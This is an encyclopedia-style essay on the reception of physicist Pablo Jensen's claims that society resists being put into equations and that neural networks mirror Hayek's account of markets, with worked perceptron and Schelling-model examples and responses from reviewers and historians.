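# Reception and criticism of Pablo Jensen's views on modelling society and AI

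## What does Pablo Jensen claim, and to whom?

Pablo Jensen is a French physicist and a research director at the CNRS, France's national research organisation. He works in the physics laboratory of the École normale supérieure (ENS) de Lyon. He argues that equations and simulations cannot capture a society the way they capture matter. He also argues that neural networks, the programs behind most of today's artificial intelligence, share a logic with Friedrich Hayek's account of markets, a founding text of neoliberalism. Jensen set out both arguments in books for general readers between 2018 and 2021. He returned to Hayek in a chapter of Alombert, Leveau-Vallier and Loreaux's *Penser l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a French collection of essays on the philosophy and politics of AI.

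### From nanostructures to society

Jensen took a doctorate in experimental condensed-matter physics, the physics of solids and liquids, and spent fifteen years modelling how nanostructures grow. GIPSA-lab, a Grenoble laboratory, gives these details in its notice for *The unexpected link between neural nets and liberalism*, a seminar he gave there in January 2019. He then moved to social systems. From 2007 to 2015 he headed the Complex Systems Institute in Lyon, which brings together more than 200 scientists from seven institutions, according to a biography from ASTP, a European association for knowledge transfer.

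Some of Jensen's social research was plain measurement. On his research page, *Page de Pablo Jensen*, he describes a study of every trip on Lyon's shared bicycles between May 2005 and December 2007. The cyclists averaged 13.5 km/h, but they took shortcuts, so a car would have had to average about 15 km/h to make the same trips in the same time. Cars in European towns average 10 to 15 km/h.

Other work was closer to social theory. Jensen collaborated with the Paris laboratory of the sociologist Bruno Latour, and the two co-wrote, with others, *The Whole is Always Smaller Than Its Parts* (2012), which later won the annual award of the *British Journal of Sociology*. The paper went back to Gabriel Tarde (1843–1904), whose social theory did without the notions of "individual" and "society". It argued that sociologists had good reason to sort their data into separate levels while information on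 particular people was slow to assemble, and that digital data sets weaken this reason. Jensen's page contrasts this with physicists' reflex to start from individuals as simple as possible and let a complex whole emerge. He calls such a simplified person a "social atom", someone whose fixed internal traits determine what they do, as an atom's properties do. So his later objection to social atoms owes something to sociology as well as to physics.

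### Three books and their readers

Seuil, a large Paris publisher, released the first of the books, *Pourquoi la société ne se laisse pas mettre en équations* (roughly, "Why society resists being put into equations"), in a popular science series in 2018. Asked about the book in CNRS News' *Why Society Cannot Be Modeled* (2018), Jensen said the political stakes were large and that he wanted to reach "the largest possible audience".

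*Deep earnings*, whose title plays on "deep learning", is a book of about a hundred pages on neural networks and neoliberalism, published in French in April 2021. C&F éditions, a small publisher in Caen, placed it in a series that also covers the opioid crisis, the urban commons and Mark Zuckerberg's influence, which suggests that the intended readers are more interested in the politics of technology than in physics. The book uses no mathematics beyond addition and multiplication.

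*Your Life in Numbers* (2021) was published a month later, in English. It reworks much of the 2018 book, adds the COVID-19 epidemic and machine learning, and opens with the French lockdown and the model that predicted 500,000 deaths if the government did nothing. The publisher describes it as a nontechnical book of 114 pages for a wide audience.

Jensen made his case to specialists elsewhere, and more briefly. In *The politics of physicists' social models* (2019), an overview for a special issue on applying statistical physics to the social sciences, he told physicists that their simple models may correct our intuitions about social mechanisms but are of doubtful relevance to real societies. In 2020 he presented the comparison with Hayek to the French association for artificial intelligence. The popular format probably affected the reception, because popular books attract reviews and interviews,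 while a modeller who disagrees with one has little professional reason to write a rebuttal.

### The claim about equations

Jensen argues that the methods of physics do not work on society. He criticises sociophysicists, who study social behaviour with models and methods from statistical physics, and researchers in neighbouring fields. They study real societies by building virtual ones, which are computer simulations in which many simple simulated people interact. The extreme case for Jensen was FuturICT, a project of several hundred European researchers that reached the final six in a competition for €1 billion of European funding. Its members proposed to uncover the hidden laws of society and to simulate the whole world with data from a planetary network of sensors. Jensen argues that physicists find laws by first making a piece of nature reproducible in a laboratory, which he compares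 to taming a tiger for the circus. People outside a laboratory have no comparably stable properties, and they react to what a model predicts about them. In *Your Life in Numbers* he concludes that social forecasts are never much better than the assumption that tomorrow will be like today.

Jensen does not reject numbers or modelling as a whole. When CNRS News asked whether every attempt at modelling was doomed, he said that was not his claim and gave the example of Thomas Schelling. In 1969 Schelling, an economist, described a model town that becomes segregated even though all its inhabitants prefer a mixed neighbourhood, because people who move ignore the effect on their neighbours. Jensen values the result because it shows that a segregated town does not necessarily have racist residents. In their own work on the model, he and his colleagues found that segregation disappears once a very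 small share of the inhabitants care about everyone's well-being.

Jensen also accepts that epidemic models deserve reasonable confidence, since both contagion and daily routines are fairly stable. He defends published indicators such as unemployment figures because they stop a government from simply declaring success, and writes, "It's not with numbers that we have a problem, but with politics." One of his examples is the airport once planned at Notre-Dame-des-Landes, near Nantes. A consultancy used very contestable data to put the benefit at €900 million, but because the calculation was public, opponents could commission a second opinion, which contradicted it.

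These concessions make Jensen's claim more reasonable but harder to test. He already accepts that models can sometimes forecast epidemics well, so a good epidemic forecast doesn't refute him. Reliable predictions where he sees no underlying regularity, such as in economic growth or the course of individual lives, would count against him.

### How a neural network learns

The comparison with Hayek depends on how a neural network learns, which Jensen explains through the work of the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt (1928–1971). *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) dates Rosenblatt's proposal for a machine called the perceptron to a January 1957 report from the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. The machine would use probabilities instead of deterministic rules and get its reliability from large numbers of simple elements. The founding article followed in 1958. The perceptron was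 the first neural network able to learn from its errors.

Rosenblatt argued against the view that the brain is a store of explicit symbols plus a calculator that applies rules to them. On that view, we recognise a cat by checking for four legs, a tail and whiskers. One of his objections, as Jensen reports it, was that an engineer who knows the task can wire the connections by hand, but a living organism has no engineer and must find the right connections by itself.

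Jensen illustrates how this can happen with a network that learns the logical function "or". The network's input is a picture made of two squares, each black or white. Each square has its own input unit, which takes the value 1 if the square is black and 0 if it is white. Both input units are connected to a single output unit, and each connection has a strength, called a weight (Jensen says "influence"). The output unit multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. If the sum is 1 or more, it fires and the answer is 1; otherwise the answer is 0. To compute "or", it should fire whenever at least one square is black.

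Nobody enters the right weights. Both start at 0, and after each picture a simple rule corrects them:

change in weight = −error × input value, where error = answer given − answer expected

Suppose the first picture has only the second square black, so the input is (0,1). The sum is 0 × 0 + 1 × 0 = 0 and the network outputs 0. The right answer was 1, so the error is 0 − 1 = −1. The second weight changes by +1 × 1 and rises to 1. The first changes by +1 × 0 and stays at 0, because its input was 0 and didn't contribute to the error.

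Jensen works through only this step, but the next one follows the same rule. The input is (1,0), and the sum is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. The output is wrong again, with an error of −1. This time the first weight rises to 1 and the second stays at 1.

| Input | Weights before | Sum | Answer | Expected | Error | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 and 1 |
| (1,0) | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 and 1 |
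| (1,1) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 1 |
| (0,0) | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 |

After two mistakes, the network gives the correct answer for all four possible pictures. The error is then always 0, so the weights stop changing. The network has learned two numbers, the strengths of its connections, and contains no written statement of the rule "or". Connectionism is the view that knowledge in general lies in such strengths rather than in explicit symbols and rules.

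The same small network also shows why researchers lost interest in perceptrons for a time. In 1969 the influential MIT researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron cannot learn "exclusive or", which requires the output unit to fire when exactly one square is black. In Jensen's set-up, each weight must be at least 1 for its square to trigger the output unit alone, but then two black squares give a sum of at least 2, so the unit fires when it shouldn't. Later researchers solved this problem by stacking units in several layers and using a more elaborate method to correct the weights. Modern networks have far more than two weights, but they also learn by adjusting them from examples.

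### Hayek and the claim about neural networks

Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) was an economist and one of the main thinkers of neoliberalism. Jensen uses that word for the doctrine that competitive markets should coordinate society because no planner can have the knowledge needed. Hayek received the Swedish central bank's prize in economics, usually called the Nobel, in 1974. Jensen recalls that Hayek told a Chilean newspaper during the Pinochet dictatorship that he preferred a liberal dictator to a democratic government without liberalism.

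Hayek's link to neural networks is a less famous book on psychology, *The Sensory Order* (1952). Jensen notes with some puzzlement, in his slides for the AI association, that the book never alludes to economics. In it, Hayek argues that the brain builds a map of the world by strengthening the connections between neurons that are active at the same time. For example, someone who cuts a finger with a knife feels the cut and the pain together, associates them, and avoids the next cut. This connectionist theory of mind appeared six years before Rosenblatt's article.

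Jensen's inquiry began with Rosenblatt's citation of Hayek's work on psychology, but how much that citation proves is less certain. Jensen calls Hayek a major source of inspiration for Rosenblatt, while the publisher's cover text calls him *the* major source. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025), a history of the field, says that Rosenblatt credited Hayek among others. The citation establishes that Rosenblatt knew Hayek's psychology, but not that he took any economics from Hayek.

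Jensen bases his own claim more on a resemblance than on that footnote. He argues that Hayek's market and a neural network both deal with a world too complex to describe in full, and that both do so without a description fixed in advance. Prices emerge from trades among many buyers and sellers, much as weights emerge from many corrections, and each trader or unit responds only to the signals that reach it. Hayek used the term "spontaneous order" for order that arises from many people's actions without a designer.

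Jensen calls this link conceptual. He leaves open whether there is also a political link, and observes that AI can equally serve a centralised state, citing China's social credit system. So the claim does not imply that engineers who use neural networks are neoliberals, or that their programs favour free markets. Nor does it make Jensen a follower of Hayek, whom he criticises for asserting but never proving that markets outperform any deliberate arrangement. He admits that neural networks work well in what he calls a framed world, a setting as stable as chess. Still, in the title of his chapter in Alombert and colleagues' collection, he asks whether neoliberalism and AI share one vision of the world.

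### Direct responses and independent work

Few publications respond directly to Jensen by naming him and discussing his claims. One that does is F. A. Mala's 2023 review of *Your Life in Numbers* in *The Mathematical Intelligencer*. There is much more independent work, which covers the same subjects and bears on his claims but does not respond to him. For example, in *How to Make a Class*, Pasquinelli (2021) draws on *The Sensory Order* to argue that Hayek, not a cyberneticist, wrote the first systematic treatise on connectionism. *The Future will not be Calculated* traces the relationship between neoliberal thought and neural networks through Hayek, Rosenblatt and the psychologist Donald Hebb.

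Jensen's work has drawn few direct responses. Pasquinelli's essay came out three months after *Deep earnings* and overlaps with it, but it is independent work rather than an endorsement or correction of Jensen. It is evidence that a reader can find a connectionist theory in Hayek without Jensen's help, which makes the historical part of Jensen's argument more credible, but it is not evidence of how his books were received.

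A forecasting study or a new result with neural networks can refute Jensen's claims even if the researchers have never heard of him, so it is a mistake to set such work aside because it does not mention him. A friendly review may contain no evidence about whether his claims are true. The lack of published objections is also weak support for his views, since most of the people best placed to object may never have read his books.

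## How did reviewers and modellers answer the claim that society resists equations?

Jensen gives four reasons why a simulation of society is more fragile than a simulation of matter. People differ from one another, nothing about them stays stable for long, very many relationships matter at once across space and time, and people react to the patterns that modellers find in their behaviour, which social scientists call reflexivity. Startup-Book's *Why society cannot be put into equations by Pablo Jensen*, a blog review of the 2018 book, translates the passage.

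The effects of many social causes don't simply add up, as forces do in physics. CNRS slides for a talk Jensen gave in 2019 use the example of a flat. Whether being on a higher floor makes it more valuable depends on whether there is a lift. His paper for physicists, published the same year, uses the example of strikes. A strike may break out when a firm introduces new technology while wages stagnate, or when it abolishes overtime while outsourcing work. None of the four causes is necessary or enough by itself, so it makes little sense to ask how much "wage stagnation" contributes to strikes in general.

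Jensen's main argument is that people lack the stability of atoms. In a chemical reaction only the electrons rearrange, and breaking the nucleus would take far more energy, so a carbon atom remains a carbon atom through any reaction. Jensen finds no such separation between what people do and what they are. He quotes the American philosopher John Dewey, who pointed out that humans are born helpless and get their beliefs and aims from living with others. On this view, a modeller can't start with fully formed individuals and then add their interactions.

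### Why the weather is easier

The weather is the obvious counterexample, since it is also complicated and meteorologists forecast it rather well. Jensen (2022), in *Méthodes numériques en physique et en sciences sociales*, notes that their forecasts are better than assuming that tomorrow will be like today or that it will match the thirty-year average for the date. He credits strong institutions that pool data and models, and above all the conservation laws, which state that mass, energy and momentum do not appear or vanish.

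His slides show how much weather models depend on these conservation laws. In the 2000s a global model divided the atmosphere into about five million cells, but forecasters had only about 50,000 observations. At first they filled the empty cells with averages from the nearest stations. Later they found it better to run several simulations from different starting conditions, calculate what each station should have measured in each simulation, and favour the simulations that came closest to the real readings. The values in the empty cells then come from a simulation that already satisfies the conservation laws, so they are consistent with one another. Jensen knows of nothing in society that could constrain a model in this way.

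The comparison also narrows his case. Weather models handle huge numbers of interacting variables, so complexity alone can't make a system impossible to model. Society differs from the atmosphere because people change their habits and can respond to a forecast in ways that alter the outcome. His argument therefore has to depend mainly on instability and reflexivity.

### Next year's growth

Jensen gives economists the same test as meteorologists. He divides the error of their growth forecasts by the error of a simple rule, that next year's growth will equal this year's. A ratio above 1 means the economists' forecasts did worse than the rule. If growth was 2% last year and 1% this year, the rule was off by 1 point and an economist who forecast 1.6% was off by 0.6 points, which gives a ratio of 0.6.

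According to Jensen, large teams with hundreds of variables do little better than the rule. The study he cites, Jobert and Persyn's *Quelques constats sur les prévisions conjoncturelles de la croissance française* (2011), reports slightly more favourable results. It examined forecasts of French growth from the first decade of the century. The Consensus forecast, which combines the forecasts of many institutions, was better than a naive one, and the forecasts of Insee, the national statistics office, were better still. The study also found that the Consensus was systematically too optimistic.

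This fits Jensen's careful wording ("not much better") but not the stronger idea that the models add nothing. *Numbers don't tell everything*, an enthusiastic review by the neurobiologist Yehezkel Ben-Ari on Le Blog de Benari, shows how easily a reader can confuse the two, since it calls economists' estimates "invariably false". The forecasters' optimism is embarrassing, but a forecast that errs in the same direction year after year has a fault that someone can correct, which is different from growth being unpredictable.

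One country over one decade is also a small sample for a claim about society. An average over ordinary years may be the wrong measure too, since the naive rule is bound to miss every turning point, and governments care most about those. Forecasters also have difficulty with turning points, and Jobert and Persyn found that they disagree more as a recession approaches. Jensen's case shows that economic equations have earned much less trust than meteorological ones, but not why. His explanation, that conservation laws are missing, is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it.

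### A few altruists in a model town

Jensen's other main case comes from his own research on Schelling's model of segregation. Jensen, Matreux and colleagues (2018), in *Giant catalytic effect of altruists in Schelling's segregation model*, use a version without ethnic groups, in which "segregation" means that residents crowd into some blocks and leave others empty. The town has Q blocks of H homes each, and residents occupy 40% of the homes. Everybody likes a half-full block best. If ρ is the occupied share of a block, each resident's satisfaction, or utility, is

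u(ρ) = 2ρ when ρ ≤ 1/2, and u(ρ) = 2(1 − ρ) when ρ > 1/2

so it rises from 0 in an empty block to 1 in a half-full one and falls back to 0 in a full one. At each step the computer picks a resident and a free home in another block at random, and the resident moves only if that increases their utility.

There is enough room for everyone to have a utility of 1, but the residents never get there. For example, one block of 100 homes might have 48 residents and another 50. Someone in the emptier block has a utility of 0.96 and would have 0.98 as the 51st resident of the other, so they move and gain 0.02. The 47 neighbours left behind and the 50 people already in the other block each lose 0.02, a total loss of 1.94. The emptier block is now less attractive, so more people leave, and eventually it stands empty.

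One can calculate the density at which the crowding stops. Every move raises a quantity that Jensen and colleagues call the link, which is the sum of the utility each resident would gain on arrival if the blocks filled one person at a time. Total utility does not tend to rise in this way. For a block more than half full, the link per resident is 2 − ρ − 1/(2ρ), which is largest at ρ = 1/√2, or about 0.71. Residents at that density have a utility of 2(1 − 1/√2), or about 0.586, when they could all have had 1.

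If a few of these egoists become altruists, they move only when the town's total utility rises. They leave the crowded blocks, because their departure helps many neighbours, and gather in a single, nearly empty one. Once that block is a little over 29% full, it offers a utility above 0.586, so an egoist moves in and others follow. When it is half full, the altruists leave for another sparse block, where the process repeats. Each round moves a few more people out of the crowded blocks, until those are also half full. The paper's title calls the altruists' effect catalytic because they are never used up.

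The share of altruists needed to reach the optimum is 1.25/Q, or 0.125% in a town of 1,000 blocks. This share shrinks towards zero as the town grows because the number of altruists needed stays at H/2, enough to half-fill one block.

A change in the population too small for any census to detect reverses Schelling's result, which had seemed robust because it held under random noise and different utility functions. The physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud had praised the calculation by Jensen's group as a clear demonstration that Adam Smith's invisible hand can fail at simple coordination. Jensen told CNRS News that he regards the reversal as a negative result, aimed at authors who had hastily concluded from Schelling that segregation is unavoidable.

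The altruist result also proved fragile. Su, Xiong and Zhang (2020), in *Intriguing effects of underlying star topology in Schelling's model with blocks*, connected the blocks in a star instead of a grid. Egoists alone then reached the best state, and average utility fell as the share of altruists rose. The 2018 result therefore shouldn't be taken as good news about altruism, and the paper did not present it that way. It noted that real people, unlike its "virtual robots", anticipate one another and disagree about what the social optimum is. All this is strong evidence against basing policy on Schelling-type models, but weaker evidence about models in general, some of which may be much less sensitive to such changes.

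### What the reviewers said

Frédérick Garcia (2019) wrote the fullest review of the 2018 book, in *Natures Sciences Sociétés*, a journal on science and society. Garcia works in an applied mathematics and computing unit of Inra, the French institute for agricultural research, so he reads the book as someone close to modelling. He calls it instructive and humble, sometimes ironic, sometimes naive, and always fascinating. He finds Jensen's case for qualitative comparative analysis persuasive. This is the sociologist Charles Ragin's method of comparing whole cases to find combinations of causes, as in the strike example.

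His reservations are mild. He remarks that Jensen's view of big data is once again rather negative, and he expects some of the journal's readers to find too much physics and modelling in the book. He doesn't dispute any of the four reasons or examine the growth comparison.

Mala's review of *Your Life in Numbers*, in a magazine read mainly by mathematicians, is only two pages long. The two blogs are favourable. Startup-Book finds Jensen "quite convincing" on the difficulty of modelling society and stresses that he does not say society is impossible to analyse. Le Blog de Benari praises his intelligence and humour and raises no objections.

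No economist or sociologist appears to have reviewed either book. This gap matters because the growth case is a criticism of economists, and sociologists have long argued over the claim that people have no stable core.

### Describing people instead of simulating them

The sharpest direct objection came earlier and was aimed at Jensen's alternative. In 2015 he wrote a short article with Bruno Latour and the digital media specialist Tommaso Venturini against agent-based models, the technical name for virtual societies. They argued that such models oversimplify people and are no longer needed, since digital traces now let researchers follow social processes directly.

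The philosopher Daniel Little replied on his blog, Understanding Society, in *ant style critique of abm* (2015). He shared several of the critics' misgivings, writing that simulations of unrest leave out leadership and organisation and probably shed little light on events in Egypt or Tunisia during the Arab Spring. But he rejected the proposal to study digital traces instead, because most social activity leaves none. He wrote that most of the people in Tahrir Square were not tweeting, that the gangs who killed Muslims in Gujarat in 2002 did not post their thoughts online, and that nobody can measure corruption in China from its digital traces. He concluded that simulation still has a place among social scientists' tools.

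Jensen's later work partly supports Little's view. One of his examples of describing real data is EducMap, a map of education research built from 55,000 articles. The team linked articles that cite the same works and used a program to find clusters. They found a few tight specialities and a majority of loose ones, where education is one subject among others, and concluded that education research is not a single discipline like psychology or economics. The method answers a real question without assuming anything about how researchers behave, but it depends on scholars citing the work they draw on, and rioters and corrupt officials don't record their influences in this way.

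Jensen also has a conceptual reply to the simulators. He sings in Ginga, a group of twelve with no leader. A modeller would treat the singers as atoms whose interactions produce the group. Jensen thinks each singer contributes a small part of a much more complicated life, and all they share is the annotated score where they write down what they have agreed, so the whole is smaller than its parts. This is an attractive way to describe a choir, but it leaves open how to compare two policies, which is what people usually want a simulation for.

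### The modellers' defence

Physicists who model society have defended the practice without mentioning Jensen. *Editorial* (Fortunato, Macy and Redner, 2013), by two physicists and the sociologist Michael Macy, introduced a special journal issue on the subject five years before Jensen's book appeared. It lists obstacles much like his: people, unlike electrons, are not identical, they learn and adapt, and correlations don't reveal causes. The three still think a physics of society is feasible. When water freezes or iron becomes magnetic, the behaviour of the whole depends on a few basic features and hardly at all on the details of the particles, and the same may be true of large crowds.

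Serge Galam, who has promoted sociophysics since the late 1970s, accepts in *Physicists, Non Physical Topics, and Interdisciplinarity* (2022) that an atom and a human being "have not much in common". He writes that the aim is to extract a few salient features that drive a particular social trend, as an addition to social science. He sets aside how the field could predict elections reliably. In her master's thesis, *Coupled Ising models and interdependent discrete choices under social influence*, Fernández del Río (2011) defends toy models as a necessary first step and admits that treating individuals as identical may make hers useless for any real problem.

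Jensen grants most of this defence, as his use of Schelling's model shows. In the CNRS interview he conceded that his book's title was "possibly also a little reductionist". He had made part of the defence himself in *Misère et splendeurs de la sociophysique* (2014). He wrote there that physicists who explain elections with unrealistic models irritated him, but he asked for some tolerance because Adolphe Quételet, the nineteenth-century Belgian astronomer who wanted a "social mechanics", had helped found sociology.

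Jensen concedes much less when modellers appeal to data. Fortunato and colleagues wrote that sociophysics "cannot avoid validation any more", now that the web supplies the evidence. He responds with the example of a model by Rémi Louf and Marc Barthelemy, which uses congestion alone to explain why larger cities have more employment centres, and which fits data from 9,000 American cities. He admires the model, but points out that firms also cluster to be near suppliers and customers, and that several mechanisms could fit such noisy data equally well, so a good fit doesn't identify the cause. This is a fair objection to one kind of test, but it has less force where data can rule a model out. For example, one article in the 2013 special issue used online data to show the inadequacies of the classic model of how rumours spread.

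Jensen's position is weakest on experiments. Garcia quotes the book as saying that controlled experiments on society are impossible, so competing hypotheses cannot be tested rigorously. Fortunato and colleagues had already noted that the web allows controlled experiments with large numbers of participants. Jensen's own article with Venturini and Latour drew on one such experiment, in which the sociologist Damon Centola found that people adopt a behaviour more readily when several of their contacts reinforce it, and that it spreads further in tightly knit networks than in random ones. Most simulations had suggested the opposite. Jensen could still reply that a result from one website may not hold in a city or in another decade, and often that will be true. But that objection only limits how widely experimental results apply, which is a much weaker claim than the book's statement that controlled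 experiments are impossible.

Jensen's last defence is political. He argues that simple models treat people as unable to understand or change their own situation, so any remedy has to come from an outside researcher or official. He adds that better predictions may be possible if a government first makes people more predictable, and cites China's plans to reward and punish citizens through "social credit". States did something milder when they fixed surnames and drew up land registers. If he is right, society's resistance to equations depends partly on how much standardisation people will accept, and the title of his book expresses a preference as well as a fact.

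## Does the comparison between neural networks and Hayek's markets hold?

Jensen makes both claims for the same reason. He thinks equations fail when applied to society because whoever writes them has to decide early which few quantities matter, and that choice throws away too much of what people know but can't spell out. Neural networks and Hayek's markets both work without such a choice.

His argument goes roughly as follows:

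1. Rosenblatt cited *The Sensory Order* when he introduced the perceptron, so neural networks have a historical connection to Hayek.
2. In that book Hayek describes a brain that learns by strengthening connections. People have different experiences, so they end up with similar but not identical maps of the world.
3. Knowledge that consists of connections is partly tacit, meaning that its owner can use it without being able to state it. One of Hayek's examples was a child who speaks grammatically without knowing the rules of grammar.
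4. A planner can work only with explicit knowledge, so no planner can gather what everybody knows.
5. Prices coordinate people anyway, much as weights coordinate the units of a network.

Jensen compares training a neural network to trading in a market. Training settles the network's weights, and each unit then sits in a "bubble" of weighted connections that determines how it responds. Trading similarly settles prices, which then form a bubble around each producer. For example, a baker who finds that flour has doubled in price bakes less, without needing to know that a harvest failed.

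Hayek also argued that the market's rules arose through selection, just as prices arise through trading, because groups with the right rules prospered and grew. Jensen calls this a doubly spontaneous order. It allowed Hayek to give market rules more legitimacy than any government's decrees, even those of an elected government. Most of the politics in Hayek's argument comes from this claim, which has no counterpart in neural networks because engineers choose a network's learning rule.

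### What Rosenblatt took from Hayek

In the founding article, *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) first mentions Hayek alongside Donald Hebb and two other students of the biological nervous system. He calls the group's work inexact and "far from rigorous", and advises readers to treat it as a set of suggestions about what to investigate. He finds the suggestions of "Hebb and Hayek" the most useful for his own theory. He then bases the perceptron on a position he attributes to Hebb, Hayek, Albert Uttley and Ross Ashby.

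Hayek shares first place with Hebb in one sentence and is one of four in the next, so it is fair to call him "a major source" but not "the major source".

Rosenblatt sums up the shared position in five assumptions. The connections in a newborn brain are largely random. Activity changes them. Similar stimuli come to excite the same cells, and rewards or punishments can help or hinder this. Which stimuli count as similar depends on the organism and its history with its environment. All five assumptions are about nervous systems, and their plausibility does not depend on Hayek's economics.

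One passage of the article does sound economic. Rosenblatt writes that his most interesting models are those in which cells compete for metabolic materials. In one version, active cells gain strength at the expense of inactive ones, while their total strength stays constant. This is probably the best evidence for a market inside the perceptron, but it is weak, because one cell's gain is another's loss, whereas Hayek's traders exchange goods because both expect to benefit.

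Three years later, in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1961) recalled that he had started out trying to explain the psychologist Karl Lashley's finding that memories seem to be spread across the brain rather than stored in one spot. He also insisted that a perceptron was primarily a model of the brain, and only secondarily of use to inventors of intelligent machines.

Jensen's own book traces the perceptron to another source, cybernetics, the science of control through feedback that the mathematician Norbert Wiener promoted. A thermostat, the simplest case, only reacts to the gap between the actual and the desired temperature, without calculating from the weather and the insulation how much heat a house needs. Wiener suggested that an animal learns to avoid an electric fence in a related way, because repeated shocks strengthen certain connections in its brain, and Rosenblatt was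 among those who developed the idea. Jensen mentions that Wiener held antimilitarist views. If a technique inherited the politics of the people who inspired it, neural networks would have inherited Wiener's as well as Hayek's, yet the US Navy paid for the perceptron.

### Other readers of Hayek

Scholars had connected Hayek's psychology with AI long before Jensen did. In a talk published as *The Connectionist Mind* (1997), the philosopher Barry Smith said he might equally well have called it "Artificial Intelligence and the Free Market Order". Pasquinelli reconstructs Hayek's reasoning backwards, from the economics to the psychology, and concludes that Hayek used his theory of the mind to support an ideological view of the market.

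The Brazilian economist Eduardo Mariutti makes many of the same points in *A economia como ciência cognitiva* (2025). He calls Hayek a kind of forerunner of connectionism and says that Hayek's ideological project rests on an explicit parallel between mind and market. He also cites Rosenblatt's 1961 book, where he says Rosenblatt openly acknowledges a debt to Hayek. Mariutti relies a good deal on Pasquinelli, and his reference list does not include Jensen. He states that he isn't trying to trace rigorously who influenced whom, so his article supports the claim that the ideas resemble each other but adds little on whether economics shaped neural networks.

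A simpler explanation for the resemblance may be that Hayek's picture of dispersed knowledge and Rosenblatt's picture of dispersed memory both owe something to the same brain research. They would then look alike even if no economic idea had passed from one man to the other. In 1920, before he chose economics, Hayek worked in Zurich as an assistant to the neuropathologist Constantin von Monakow, whom Mariutti presents as an early proponent of the view that the brain is decentralised and can reorganise itself after an injury. In *The Sensory Order*, Hayek also drew on Lashley's work. Jensen can correctly reply that Hayek said his concern with social theory drove him back to psychology, but this shows a political motive in Hayek, not in Rosenblatt.

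Even the connectionist reading of Hayek is open to dispute. Joshua Rust, in *Hayek, Connectionism, and Scientific Naturalism* (2011), grants that much in *The Sensory Order* supports it. Hayek did propose a network of associations as the mechanism by which the mind comes to reflect the general features of the physical world. But Rust thinks Hayek was asking a different question from the philosophers who now call themselves connectionists, and that commentators have "wrongly shoehorned" him into their camp. This matters less for Jensen's comparison, which depends only on the mechanism.

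The fullest account of how computer scientists received Hayek is *Hayek and the Machines* (2025), a working paper by the economist James Caton for Duke University's centre for the history of economics. Caton reports that the organisers of a 1960 symposium on self-organisation invited Hayek to speak. Poor health kept him from giving a paper, but he chaired Rosenblatt's talk. Marvin Minsky also knew *The Sensory Order* and attacked its last chapter, where Hayek argues that a brain can never explain its own operations. Minsky replied that a general-purpose machine with enough external memory can answer any question about a description of itself that a larger machine could.

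According to Caton, computer scientists did not cite Hayek between the 1960s and 1988. Neural networks were already being revived by then, so Hayek's direct influence on modern networks looks weaker than his influence on Rosenblatt. Two of the computer scientists who cited him in 1988, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler, drew on his economics to design markets in which programs compete for storage and processing time. They did not use *The Sensory Order*. Hayek's economics therefore influenced computer scientists' work on artificial markets, not on neural networks. Caton does not discuss Jensen.

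### From a theory of knowledge to a policy

Even a strong historical link would not settle the political question. The economists Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi accept Hayek's description of the market as a system that processes information, and they call his criticism of equilibrium theory an enormous contribution. The Santa Fe Institute's *Hayek's market algorithm is not the road to laissez faire* (2017) explains that they deny laissez-faire follows from this description. When people treat prices as information, the results aren't always good for the economy. A buyer may take a rising price as a sign that others know something and buy too, which raises the price further and can lead to a bubble and a crash.

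Bowles adds that the Nordic countries combine personal liberty with economic dynamism, even though they adopted the very policies Hayek opposed, including wage floors, collective bargaining and redistributive taxes. The three economists wrote four years before *Deep earnings*, so their work is independent of it. Their criticism mainly weakens Hayek's position. It weakens Jensen's only if he thinks that accepting Hayek's theory of knowledge requires accepting Hayek's politics.

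The British cybernetician Stafford Beer shared much of Hayek's philosophy of knowledge, including the view that no central office can know everything, but he was a socialist. In the early 1970s he designed a system called Cybersyn for Salvador Allende's government in Chile, to coordinate nationalised factories while leaving them considerable freedom. The project ended with the coup of Augusto Pinochet, whose regime Hayek later defended.

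Li Vigni's *Hayek at the Santa Fe Institute* offers better evidence that models can have political content. It draws on interviews, publications and archives to study the American centre where the sciences of complexity took shape. Li Vigni concludes that the institute's notion of "complex adaptive systems" promotes "a Darwinian and capitalist view of the economy", and that the institute organised itself in a similar way, as an agile body in a competitive environment. Yet Bowles is a professor there, so a research tradition can evidently favour a market-like picture of society without determining what its members think about wages or taxes. A similar study of the laboratories that build neural networks would support Jensen's argument better than any of Rosenblatt's footnotes.

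Some cultural theorists go further than Jensen. Halpern, in *Models, Markets, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the idea of self-organising networks has shaped both financial markets and AI, and has led to a "financialization of cognition". *The Future will not be Calculated* says that Hayek, Hebb and Rosenblatt all believed minds, machines and economies can evolve and adapt without government. This fits Hayek well, but Rosenblatt's five assumptions don't support the claim about him, since they don't mention economies or governments.

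Jensen is more careful, at least in the body of his argument. He leaves the political link open. Besides China's social credit system, he imagines a government that uses AI to enforce limits on pollution and justifies the control by the ecological transition. Mariutti describes another possibility, in which a few global companies compete to track people's clicks, voices and images. Nobody plans the whole, and the algorithms combine scattered knowledge much as Hayek's market does, but the aim is to shape how people behave. If the same technique suits a planner, a market and a few large companies, the subtitle of *Deep earnings*, which puts neoliberalism "at the heart of neural networks", overstates Jensen's argument.

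Jensen's political criticism is aimed mainly at Hayek. He says that Hayek's individuals resemble neurons, free within their local surroundings but subject to an outside design over which they have no say. They may use their knowledge *in* society, but Hayek rules out using knowledge *about* society to change it. One can accept this criticism without believing that Hayek influenced AI.

### Weights and prices

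The most serious difficulty with the analogy concerns goals. Developers choose a neural network's objective function, the quantity that training makes it raise or lower. In the "or" example, somebody knew the right answer to every picture and supplied the error, but nobody has a list of correct prices against which to measure a market's errors.

Hayek emphasized this difference. In a passage that Mariutti quotes, he defines an economy in the strict sense as an arrangement in which someone deliberately allocates resources to a single order of ends, and says that the market is "nothing of the kind". By that definition, a network in training is more like a planned economy than a market.

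Jensen's comparison is stronger on emergence. Hayek thought that people who change the rules of a spontaneous order can influence only its general character, not its details. The same is largely true of neural network engineers, who choose the goal, the architecture and the learning rule but not the weights, and usually can't explain what a particular weight is for.

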